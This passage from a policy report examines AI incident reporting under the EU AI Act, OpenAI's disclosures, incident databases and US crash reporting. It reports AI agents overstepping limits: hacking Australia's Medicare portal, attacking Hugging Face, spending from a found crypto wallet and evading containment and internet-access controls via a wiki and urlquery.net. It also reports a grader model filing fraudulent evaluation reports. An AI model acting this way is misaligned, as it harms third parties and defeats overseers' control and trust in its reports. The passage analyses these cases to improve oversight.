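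Neither account mentions Article 73 by name, so the article may have formally taken effect in August. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for those systems, so companies probably don't have to file Article 73 reports today.

The guidance is late as well. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, with a reporting template, on 26 September and took comments until 7 November. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted a final version. According to the draft, reporting is meant first to help authorities notice harmful patterns early, and second to make providers accountable (European Commission, 2025). These learning and enforcement uses tend to conflict, and under Article 73 a single report has to serve both.

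Article 73 matters for the two-step plan because it is the part of the Act most likely to produce a lot of evidence. It covers many companies and ordinary harms that regulators already know how to investigate, but it has not produced any evidence yet.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 55 requires companies to report "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. For a specific deadline, companies look to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply. OpenAI signed it in 2025.

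The Code gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The five-day deadline goes beyond the Act, because a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four outcomes listed in Article 3(49). In November 2025 the Commission published a template for reports about models with systemic risk, separate from the draft template for high-risk systems.

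Companies that sign the Code recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that this wording removes a reason to interpret the threshold narrowly. It probably helps a little, but it does not give a company immunity, and the Commission could still discover a breach of another duty from the facts in a report.

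Hennis, who writes for a compliance training firm, also points out that the Code covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify systemic risks, and must reassess their whole safety framework if near misses suggest that those risks are no longer acceptable. A near miss can also be grounds for updating the report on a particular model. These provisions don't require signatories to report the near miss itself to the AI Office. The Office would learn of near misses indirectly, from changes in signatories' other documents, so it could not count them.

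### Three OpenAI incidents

The Hugging Face attack easily fits the Code's five-day category. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due on 25 July, ten days before SB 53's deadline would have fallen. OpenAI reported the attack even though it is harder to fit into the Act's definition of a serious incident, because nobody died and there was no irreversible damage to critical infrastructure. The most likely grounds under that definition are serious harm to property or a breach of data protection law, which protects a fundamental right in the EU.

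The RubyGems incident happened in May but became public only on 11 September, when independent security researchers published their findings. They said OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which broke this news, suggests the company may interpret "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

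That interpretation is easy to defend. If the agents tried to break in and failed, the event was a near miss, which Article 55 does not cover. If they succeeded, whether it was a serious incident would depend on the harm that followed, which nobody outside OpenAI and RubyGems can easily establish. The disagreement over the facts matters more than the one over the law, because OpenAI decides from its own account of events whether an incident meets the definition, and here outside researchers dispute that account.

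In the third event, thousands of OpenAI's agents posted around 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. Over about two months in the spring, they exchanged answers to test questions and shared tricks for evading the restrictions meant to contain them. Researchers published the story on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had received an incident report. Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* linked the report to the site that OpenAI's agents had hijacked, which AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) identified as DSEwiki. The Next Web also linked the report to the wiki. But eleven days after Regnier's statement, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the German-language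 site.

The contradiction is hard to resolve. The words AFP quotes from Regnier, "We have indeed received an incident report", don't name an event, and he could have meant the report on Hugging Face. The first three outlets were all covering the same confirmation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Euractiv wrote later, but it quotes no official on this point. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI had reported one or two of the three events, which makes it hard to estimate a reporting fraction even for incidents that made headlines around the world.

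If OpenAI did report the wiki, it probably went beyond its legal duty. Hennis finds that none of the four outcomes clearly applies: there were no deaths, no loss of infrastructure and no known breach of rights, and filling a dormant site with chatter did no serious damage to property. It would also be odd for OpenAI to report the wiki but not RubyGems, where researchers allege an attempted intrusion. Euractiv's version, in which OpenAI reported only the most serious of the three incidents, would be more consistent. However, OpenAI had just publicly promised to disclose more about its agents' misbehaviour, and a voluntary report on the wiki would have fit that promise.

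Of the two best-known cases, OpenAI internally treated Hugging Face as a security incident, with the usual response procedure, and the wiki as misalignment, meaning the agents behaved in ways nobody had intended (*The Next Web's OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). The Code sets a deadline for reporting security incidents but not for reporting misbehaviour that causes no measurable harm. A regulator hoping to prevent a later catastrophe would want to know about both.

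Timing is just as uncertain, because the Commission would not say when OpenAI's report arrived. The Next Web notes that outside researchers found the wiki takeover, but it also cites Reuters' finding that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before they spoke publicly. If so, at least part of the delay came after detection, when the company had to decide what to disclose and when. The Code lists watching public forums among the methods a company may use to monitor its models after release, which could help catch such events sooner.

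### Whether the duty covers tests

All the arguments so far assume that the Act applies to agents that escape from a test, but Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters calls the Hugging Face attack the most consequential AI security incident to date, but concludes that this exemption probably puts it outside the reporting duty.

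Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch take a different view in a Lawfare article whose title says that the Act mandates reporting "if we're lucky". They argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

A provider's duties under Article 55 begin once it places a model on the market, so the duty to report an incident could depend on whether a released model happened to be involved. OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible for the attack was an internal research model that it had never released. But another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance pointed out, so OpenAI had a released model to report on. If the next escape involves only unreleased models, a company could argue that it has no duty to report, however much damage they do. This gap would cover the most capable models during their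 first months, when they are still inside the company and regulators have the least experience with them.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews reporting, quotes an unnamed official who said the Commission would not enforce the AI Act during testing, but that "the AI Act becomes enforceable" once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The attack met this condition because Hugging Face has customers in the EU. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

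Scannell's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of placing a product on the market, but the Commission's better serves the law's purpose, since people outside the laboratory need protection whether or not the escaped model is for sale. Even if the courts accept it, the Commission's reading has a practical weakness, because a company can't know that it has to report an escape until it knows that the escape affected the EU. OpenAI took eleven days just to learn that its agents were inside Hugging Face. Neither reading would require a company to report an attack that affected only American servers and customers, although such an attack might reveal just as much about the model.

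### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office has also sought information beyond incident reports. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Cornelißen reports that there were more than 30 recipients, most of them companies not already in informal contact with the Office. The requests came after the Hugging Face attack, but they also covered copyright and transparency, so they look more like the planned start of enforcement than a response to one incident. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model, which gives it sources other than the developer.

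The requests that followed the incidents more directly became public on 14 October. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny, the requests went to OpenAI about Hugging Face and to Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office sent them after deciding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. The Commission's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, had warned Virkkunen the week before that many incidents might be going unreported.

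By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's newsletter, the questions included how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

In the first question, the AI Office asks companies for the number of incidents, which the reporting duty is supposed to supply. This is a limited form of active surveillance that makes up for what the reports left out. It is stronger than waiting for reports, because a company that gives a false or incomplete answer risks a separate fine. But the answers still come from the companies, which can count only the incidents they have detected. In an open letter that Uuk also summarises, several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament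 asked the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims itself.

The Commission has the legal power to demand access to a model and run its own evaluations, and in extreme cases to restrict a model or order a recall. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism within Europe that the Commission enforces the Act too slowly and with too few resources. The Commission is also unlikely to learn much from official inquiries into individual accidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the European system does not require independent investigations of incidents, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with one another.

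### From a report to a rule

The Commission can change some of the rules around these duties without a new law. Article 7 lets it add uses to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. In deciding whether to add a use, it must consider the harm that use has already caused, as shown, for example, by reports to national authorities. Article 112 requires it to consider once a year whether the list needs changing. Together these articles are the closest the Act comes to the two-step plan. The annual review is a weak evidence trigger because the Commission must look at the evidence but doesn't have to act on it, however many incidents there are.

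For general-purpose models, Article 51 allows the Commission to adjust the computing threshold for systemic risk. The AI Office can encourage a revision of the Code of Practice, which could extend the reporting deadlines to near misses, although companies would still choose whether to sign the Code. The Commission must also reassess its Article 73 guidance regularly, but it cannot change the definition of a reportable incident in Article 3(49) on its own. As in California, that takes new legislation.

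These powers are badly matched to the reports that exist. Incident reports could most directly change the list in Annex III, but reports about high-risk systems have probably not started. Current reports concern general-purpose models, which Annex III does not regulate. For those models, the Commission mostly has a voluntary code and a threshold based on computing power, and nothing about the Hugging Face attack suggests that the threshold was in the wrong place. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, adds that providers' own criteria still partly determine what counts as safe or compliant, and that the Office has little power over those criteria.

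An incident can lead to a binding obligation more quickly, but only for one company. Before the Commission orders a provider to reduce a risk, it usually holds a structured dialogue in which the provider can offer commitments. The Commission can then make these binding. OpenAI, for example, could end up with enforceable limits on how it tests models while its competitors face no such limits.

So far, the incidents have led the Commission to demand more information and to argue for a wider reading of the testing exemption. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that they have also revived calls for an AI liability law, after the EU withdrew an earlier proposal. None of these is a new rule. The wider reading could have the largest effect, because it would bring some laboratory accidents within the reporting duty without changing the Act's text, but a court could reject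 it.

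## Company disclosures and public databases of AI incidents

California keeps its incident reports confidential, and the EU AI Act makes no one responsible for combining or publishing the reports it requires. The public record of AI incidents therefore consists mostly of what companies volunteer and what journalists notice. Companies describe a few events in detail, while databases compiled from news stories cover thousands with much less information about each.

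### OpenAI's list of cases

Before September 2026, OpenAI disclosed misbehaviour by its models mainly as research. For example, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in ways the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused internal access and built new tests. After outside researchers exposed the wiki takeover, the company said in a statement carried in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

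On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six safety incidents and published a procedure for handling later ones. Any employee may flag a suspected incident (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if the case is ready and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which usually involve third parties, take longer, so the slowest track covers the cases outsiders have most reason to hear about. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Axios that the company hoped its disclosures would help inform "shared standards and regulations".

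A month later the list had grown to 19 cases. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most happened in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet online, reasoned that the money in it was "effectively abandoned" and spent some to finish its task.

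The table gives the dates for six cases, including the attack on Hugging Face. A dash marks a missing date or a lag that can't be calculated because a date is missing.

| Case | Happened | OpenAI found it | Affected party told | Made public | Event to discovery | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files uploaded to public hosting sites | October 2025 and January 2026 | – | – | 16 September | – | about 11 and 8 months |
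| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | up to 54 days | 97 days |
| Hospital-bed data | June | – | – | by 16 October | – | 3½ to 4½ months |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | – | by 16 October | 67 to 96 days | about 16 weeks |
| Hugging Face | 9 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 11 days | 12 days |
| Automated grader's false reports | 6 October | by 16 October | – | by 16 October | at most 10 days | at most 10 days |

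OpenAI found the Hugging Face attack relatively quickly, with help from a victim that had noticed and announced the break-in. When nobody outside the company complained, OpenAI could take two or three months to discover an incident. This may be partly because it uses AI models to grade other models' work. In the hospital-bed case, the grader did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. In the October case, the misbehaving model was itself a grader, and it tried to upload fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

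In a passage that Forlini quotes, OpenAI says it has extended its misalignment monitoring to all evaluation traffic and all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The quick discovery in October fits that account but is weak evidence for it. A list compiled in mid-October can include only the October incidents that OpenAI found within days. Incidents that take three months to find are not on it yet, so discovery lags for recent incidents look shorter than they will turn out to be.

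Anthropic has also volunteered information about its incidents, but any difference between the two companies' totals would mostly reflect how hard each looked for incidents and how much it chose to publish.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

The best-documented delay concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

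OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. It then hacked into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

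OpenAI told Australia on 10 September by emailing an address where the public can send cybersecurity tips. The email described a "security vulnerability" and said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to personal information. Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent.

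Discovery took up to 54 days and notification at least another 29. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August and a law had given it 15 days from then, as SB 53 does for incidents it covers, Services Australia would have heard by 27 August. That is two weeks sooner than it did, but still 69 days after the breach. A deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the time before discovery, which was the longest part of the delay. But OpenAI may have known before 12 August. In that case, more of the delay came from deciding what to say, and a deadline would have helped more.

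Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the company's slow disclosure. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the incident may also have compromised three other government systems. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and now has a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027.

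This somewhat supports the two-step plan, since an incident with no known victim prompted a government to act within weeks. But the evidence was a single embarrassing email that OpenAI sent voluntarily. No regulator was tracking the number of incidents, and the proposed law will come at least six months after the breach.

### What outsiders found

Researchers at Transluce, an AI research organisation, also came across the Australian activity, in scans on urlquery.net, a security service that scans web pages. Agents had been sending requests through the service to get around limits on their internet access. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) identifies about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents, and traces complex use of the service back to 6 March, at least two months before the incidents then publicly known. It also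 reports attempts to hack three public data providers, including the Australian health institute, and links at least some of the activity to agents that others had attributed to OpenAI.

Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics startup, then found that agents had been collecting data from 55 websites between March and 20 September, including those of the FBI and the Mayo Clinic. The startup had begun looking only days before it published its findings, Smalley reports in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (2026).

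This is active surveillance by volunteers. It was fast, but it works only where agents leave traces in records that outsiders can read. Most of the data that Asymmetric saw agents collect was public, so these cases are better evidence of how agents behave than of the damage they cause. On 6 October, Altman said that OpenAI would disclose more incidents but none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*), though his statement could cover only the incidents OpenAI had found.

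### How the databases collect cases

Two public databases cover AI incidents of every kind. One of them, the AI Incident Database (AIID), relies on people who submit news articles and, less often, academic papers, legal filings or social media posts. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors read about an incident and pass the article on. Human editors then decide whether each submission describes a distinct event in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did.

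The database held 657 incidents in May 2024 (*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, 2025), about 1,200 in October 2025 and 1,460 by mid-2026. It grew by a little over 30 entries a month in both periods, although far more people were using AI by the end. The steady pace may reflect how many articles a small group can submit and edit as much as how often AI causes harm.

The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news platform into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant stories. By mid-2026 it had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The monitor processes news in four-day windows, so it may create a second entry for the same event when newspapers return to the story a week later. It also picks up general articles about trends.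 When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they got 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

Databases also make the opposite error, counting several incidents as one. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is a single entry, with an AI-written summary, that covers breaches at several companies. Much of the gap between 1,460 and 9,218 therefore comes from how each database decides what counts as one incident.

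News stories also rarely explain why an AI agent did what it did. Investigators would need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). OpenAI's disclosures include some of this, such as the model's written reasoning about the wallet. For rulemaking, these disclosures are better evidence of what causes incidents than of how often they happen.

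### Six filters between an event and an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to reach a database:

1. *Detection*: the harm happens and somebody could notice it.
2. *Attribution*: somebody recognises it as a failure of AI.
3. *Recording*: somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
4. *Disclosure*: the record reaches a person who reports it.
5. *Capture*: the database picks up that report.
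6. *Scope*: the report fits the database's definition.

As in the reporting chain, losses multiply, so if half of all events passed each filter, only one in 64 would become an entry. The losses are also uneven. An American chatbot's shocking reply will probably pass every filter, because it spreads online and the company has to respond. The researchers contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Nobody there can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the problem.

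Specialised lists have the same weakness. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in it, and that people seldom report safeguards that worked. It therefore does not present its counts as estimates of how common failures are. Companies also have an incentive to publish less, because doing so can improve their apparent record.

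### Why a rising count is ambiguous

The number of recorded incidents can rise for at least four reasons: AI may do more harm per use, people may use it more, journalists may pay more attention, or companies may get better at detection. The cases on OpenAI's list, for example, cluster in May and June. The models of those months may have behaved worse, OpenAI may have run more agents then, or the Hugging Face attack in July may have made the company search the preceding weeks most carefully. To separate these explanations, an outsider would need a monthly count of OpenAI's runs, more precise than "billions," and would need to know how thoroughly the company searched them.

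*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, notes that public interest inflates the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database, but that the count can also drop because journalists lose interest in a type of failure once it becomes routine. It suggests that underreporting is probably the much larger effect.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate harm and exposure separately when studying how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among American users who sought support. The AIID contained two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. To estimate exposure, the researchers took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied that share to all chatbots. This gave an estimated 4 million relevant conversations in 2024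 and 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's figures on how often its models gave undesired responses to estimate 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

On this estimate, total harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so the share of conversations that went wrong fell from 60% to about 33%. Each conversation may have become safer, even though a regulator looking only at the database would think that chatbots were becoming more dangerous. But the estimated improvement depends entirely on OpenAI's measurements, because the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's failure rate. The conclusion is weaker if other companies' chatbots improved less or if OpenAI graded its models generously. The researchers gave it a probability of only 59%.

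They could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams at all. Attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attempts go unreported, so there is no usable measure of exposure, which is a serious gap for rules on catastrophic misuse.

### A test against mandatory reports

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow the methods epidemiologists use to work with incomplete counts of disease. They adjust AIID counts for reporting delays, exposure and media attention, then try to place each type of incident in one of six phases. The phases range from no evidence of any occurrence, through rapid expansion, to rare and under control. Each would call for a different government response, such as early monitoring or mandatory audits.

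Self-driving cars provide a way to test news-based incident counts, because California requires companies that test such cars to report collisions within ten days. If news-based counts were a reasonable substitute for mandatory reports, the two should rise and fall together. From January 2019 to February 2025, the news-based AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded at most four incidents a month, while California recorded as many as 22. The correlation between the two series was 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late news coverage raised the correlation only to 0.20. The two sources put the same month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

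California recorded at least one self-driving car collision every month, but more than half of those months had no incident in the AIID. This weakens the case for basing regulation on news reports, since self-driving cars get more press attention than most uses of AI. Raw AIID counts were flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles, calculated using the state's mileage records, appeared to fall. The fall was small enough to be chance, but researchers could not have checked for it without the mileage data.

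There is no official count of deepfakes. Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Recorded incidents surged in 2023, but after adjustment the lasting increase began in March 2022. The pattern held when they varied several of the model's settings. However, the number of programmers who bookmark a tool is a poor guide to the number of fakes people make with it, and changing the settings cannot correct for that.

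The researchers conclude that experts should judge the phase, using the data as one input. As a demonstration, they used AIID entries to identify when the operators Waymo and Cruise changed the scale of their testing in California. This is a sensible use of the database but a weak test, because the team had already analysed the state's collision record.

### Has anyone estimated the reporting fraction?

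Nobody appears to have estimated what fraction of AI incidents in general is reported, and the closest comparisons have problems. Dividing the AI Incident Database's 12 entries on self-harm by 4 million conversations gives three per million, but a single entry can summarise thousands of conversations, and most people would never report one bad reply. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, while its public list a month earlier had 19 cases. This suggests that it had published less than a quarter of them, if both figures count the same kind of event, which they may not.

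Estimating what fraction of incidents get reported requires a second count from an independent source. In medicine, researchers can get one by searching patient records. Statisticians can also compare two incomplete lists, a method called capture–recapture. If one list has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 40 appear on both, then the first list caught half of the second. If the lists are independent, the first probably caught half of all incidents too, which implies a total of 200. The AIID and the OECD monitor are poorly suited to this method because both draw on the news. They would share the incidents that made headlines and miss the rest, so the method would make them look far more complete than they are. OpenAI's internal logs and the web records that outside researchers searched would be a better pair, provided each side compiled its list before seeing the other's.

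Until someone does this, the unreported share limits what even a careful analyst can conclude. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) treats that share as unknown and calculates the range of possible answers. In a simple version of the calculation, suppose half of reported incidents involve agents escaping a test environment and 90% of incidents go unreported. Escapes would then make up 5% of all incidents if none of the unreported ones were escapes, and 95% if all of them were.

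## Crash reports for automated driving in the United States

The two-step plan has been tried longest on self-driving cars. California's collision reports, which Abraham and colleagues compared with news coverage, come only from companies testing in that state. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes and enforces federal vehicle safety standards, has collected crash reports nationwide since summer 2021. It has used them in investigations that led to recalls but has not yet issued a binding standard for how an automated car must drive.

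### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) requires crash reports under a power the agency already had. The vehicle safety act allows it to order any person to file reports or answer questions. Such an order binds only the companies that the agency names and serves. This one now covers 106 companies, including carmakers, software suppliers and robotaxi operators.

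The order treats two kinds of technology differently. A Level 2 driver assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must stay fully engaged. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all of the driving, at least in some conditions. Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, use such a system.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, sets two deadlines:

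- *Five days*, if somebody dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a crash after which a vehicle has to be towed away also counts.
- *The 15th of the following month*, for less serious crashes involving automated driving systems. These count if the damage will probably exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle struck something.

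A crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of it. NHTSA chose this window to allow for the handover between software and driver, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the software is in control. The window also prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the software switched off a second before impact.

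The time limit for reporting starts when a company has "notice" of a crash, meaning information from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint. The company must report even if it hasn't verified the information or disagrees with it. NHTSA wanted the definitions to be broad and objective so that companies would make fewer judgement calls. It asks whether an air bag deployed, which leaves a company lawyer much less room for interpretation than the question a developer must decide under SB 53, whether an event demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk".

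The disadvantage is that the order covers only crashes, which must involve a physical impact. If a robotaxi speeds past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, the incident is not reportable.

### Three amendments

| Version | In force | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Original order | Issued 29 June 2021 | One-day reports of serious crashes, monthly reports of other automated driving crashes |
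| First amendment | 12 August 2021 | A web portal for filing, with no change in substance |
| Second amendment | 15 May 2023 | Five-day deadline for some less serious crashes, new definition of "engaged" |
| Third amendment | 16 June 2025 | No one-day deadline, a $1,000 threshold for some minor crashes, fewer duplicate reports |

The law firm Buchalter (2023) wrote that early versions of NHTSA's Standing General Order required a company to report a serious crash within a day and update the report after ten days. NHTSA made the second amendment partly in response to industry complaints, according to *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023).

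The third amendment changed the most. Carmakers no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle was towed away. Operators of automated vehicles also have to report fewer crashes that cause only minor damage. For example, an operator no longer has to report a crash in which a human driver bumps into a robotaxi waiting at a red light and does $800 of damage, but must still report one in which the robotaxi reverses into a post and does $200 of damage. This sensibly removes crashes that reveal little about the software, but it makes counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version dropped some reports and did little about underreporting.

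In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA responds to public comments and rejects nearly every proposed change. It declines to require companies to report mileage or near misses, or to require independent verification, mainly because of the extra burden on companies. It also asks the White House budget office to reinstate its approval for collecting the reports. Federal law requires that approval, and the last one, from March 2023, was for three years. The order itself runs until April 2028.

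In the notice, NHTSA expects about 3,704 Level 2 crash reports a year, which it says is consistent with what it has received under the new criteria. It expects another 5,425 about automated driving systems, including 2,810 under the five-day deadline. Together that is about 9,100 crash reports a year, six times the number of incidents the AI Incident Database had collected in total by mid-2026. The reports take much less work than an investigation of a rogue AI agent, since NHTSA assumes two hours for each, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time.

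Companies must report a crash whoever was at fault, so these figures do not measure harm caused by automation. NHTSA acknowledges in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that companies sometimes labelled driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and that some crashes appear more than once.

### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

Even when reporting is mandatory, companies can report only the crashes they know about. Robotaxi operators usually learn of a crash quickly because they own their cars, which have many sensors and send data back. Most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private drivers. If such a car can't transmit crash data, the manufacturer may hear of a crash only when the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was on.

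Manufacturers with better crash-detection equipment look worse in the data. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 reportable crashes in a year, and one detects 90% of them and the other 15%. The first will report 900 crashes and the second 150, although their cars are equally safe. By August 2025, Tesla had reported more than 2,300 crashes and accounted for 40 of the 43 fatal ones, according to a repost of a Verge article. Tesla's drivers may rely on the system more, or in riskier places, but Tesla also collects more data from its cars than most competitors do. It is impossible to tell from the public files how much each factor contributes.

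Tesla misses crashes too. NHTSA's Autopilot investigators found in 2024 that the company mostly received data when an air bag or similar device had fired, and that air bags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. This is less of a problem for serious collisions between cars, where air bags usually fire, than for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, which often don't set them off. A crash can also be violent enough to destroy the equipment that would have reported it. According to a 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office, this has reportedly happened in several fatal Tesla crashes.

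Other crashes reach NHTSA late. In August 2025 the agency opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened "several months or more" earlier. The order had required Tesla to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla submitted many of the reports in a single batch and the rest gradually. The company blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Even if the delay was accidental, an analyst who plotted the reports by submission date would have seen a quiet period followed by a surge.

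Late reports can draw penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Fifty reports that were each 100 days late could reach that cap, which is far higher than SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation.

A company may claim confidentiality for three items, which are then redacted from the public crash reports: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla routinely did so for its written accounts in the files from the order's first years. NHTSA can read the full text, so redaction does not prevent the agency from writing a rule. But outside researchers lose the three items that would most help them work out why a crash happened and whether a later software version fixed the problem.

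Several commenters wanted NHTSA to require independent checks of the crash reports. The agency replied that verification would delay the reports, and that it already compares them with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. This comparison is a modest form of active surveillance, and it can find missing crashes only if they were recorded elsewhere.

### The report that left out the dragging

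The most serious known case of false reporting involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA on time, but its written reports left out the dragging.

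That omission removed the most useful part of the evidence. A careful human driver might also have hit a person suddenly thrown in front of the car, but moving off with someone trapped underneath was a failure of the automated system that engineers could fix. Anyone who relied on Cruise's reports would probably have attributed the crash to bad luck.

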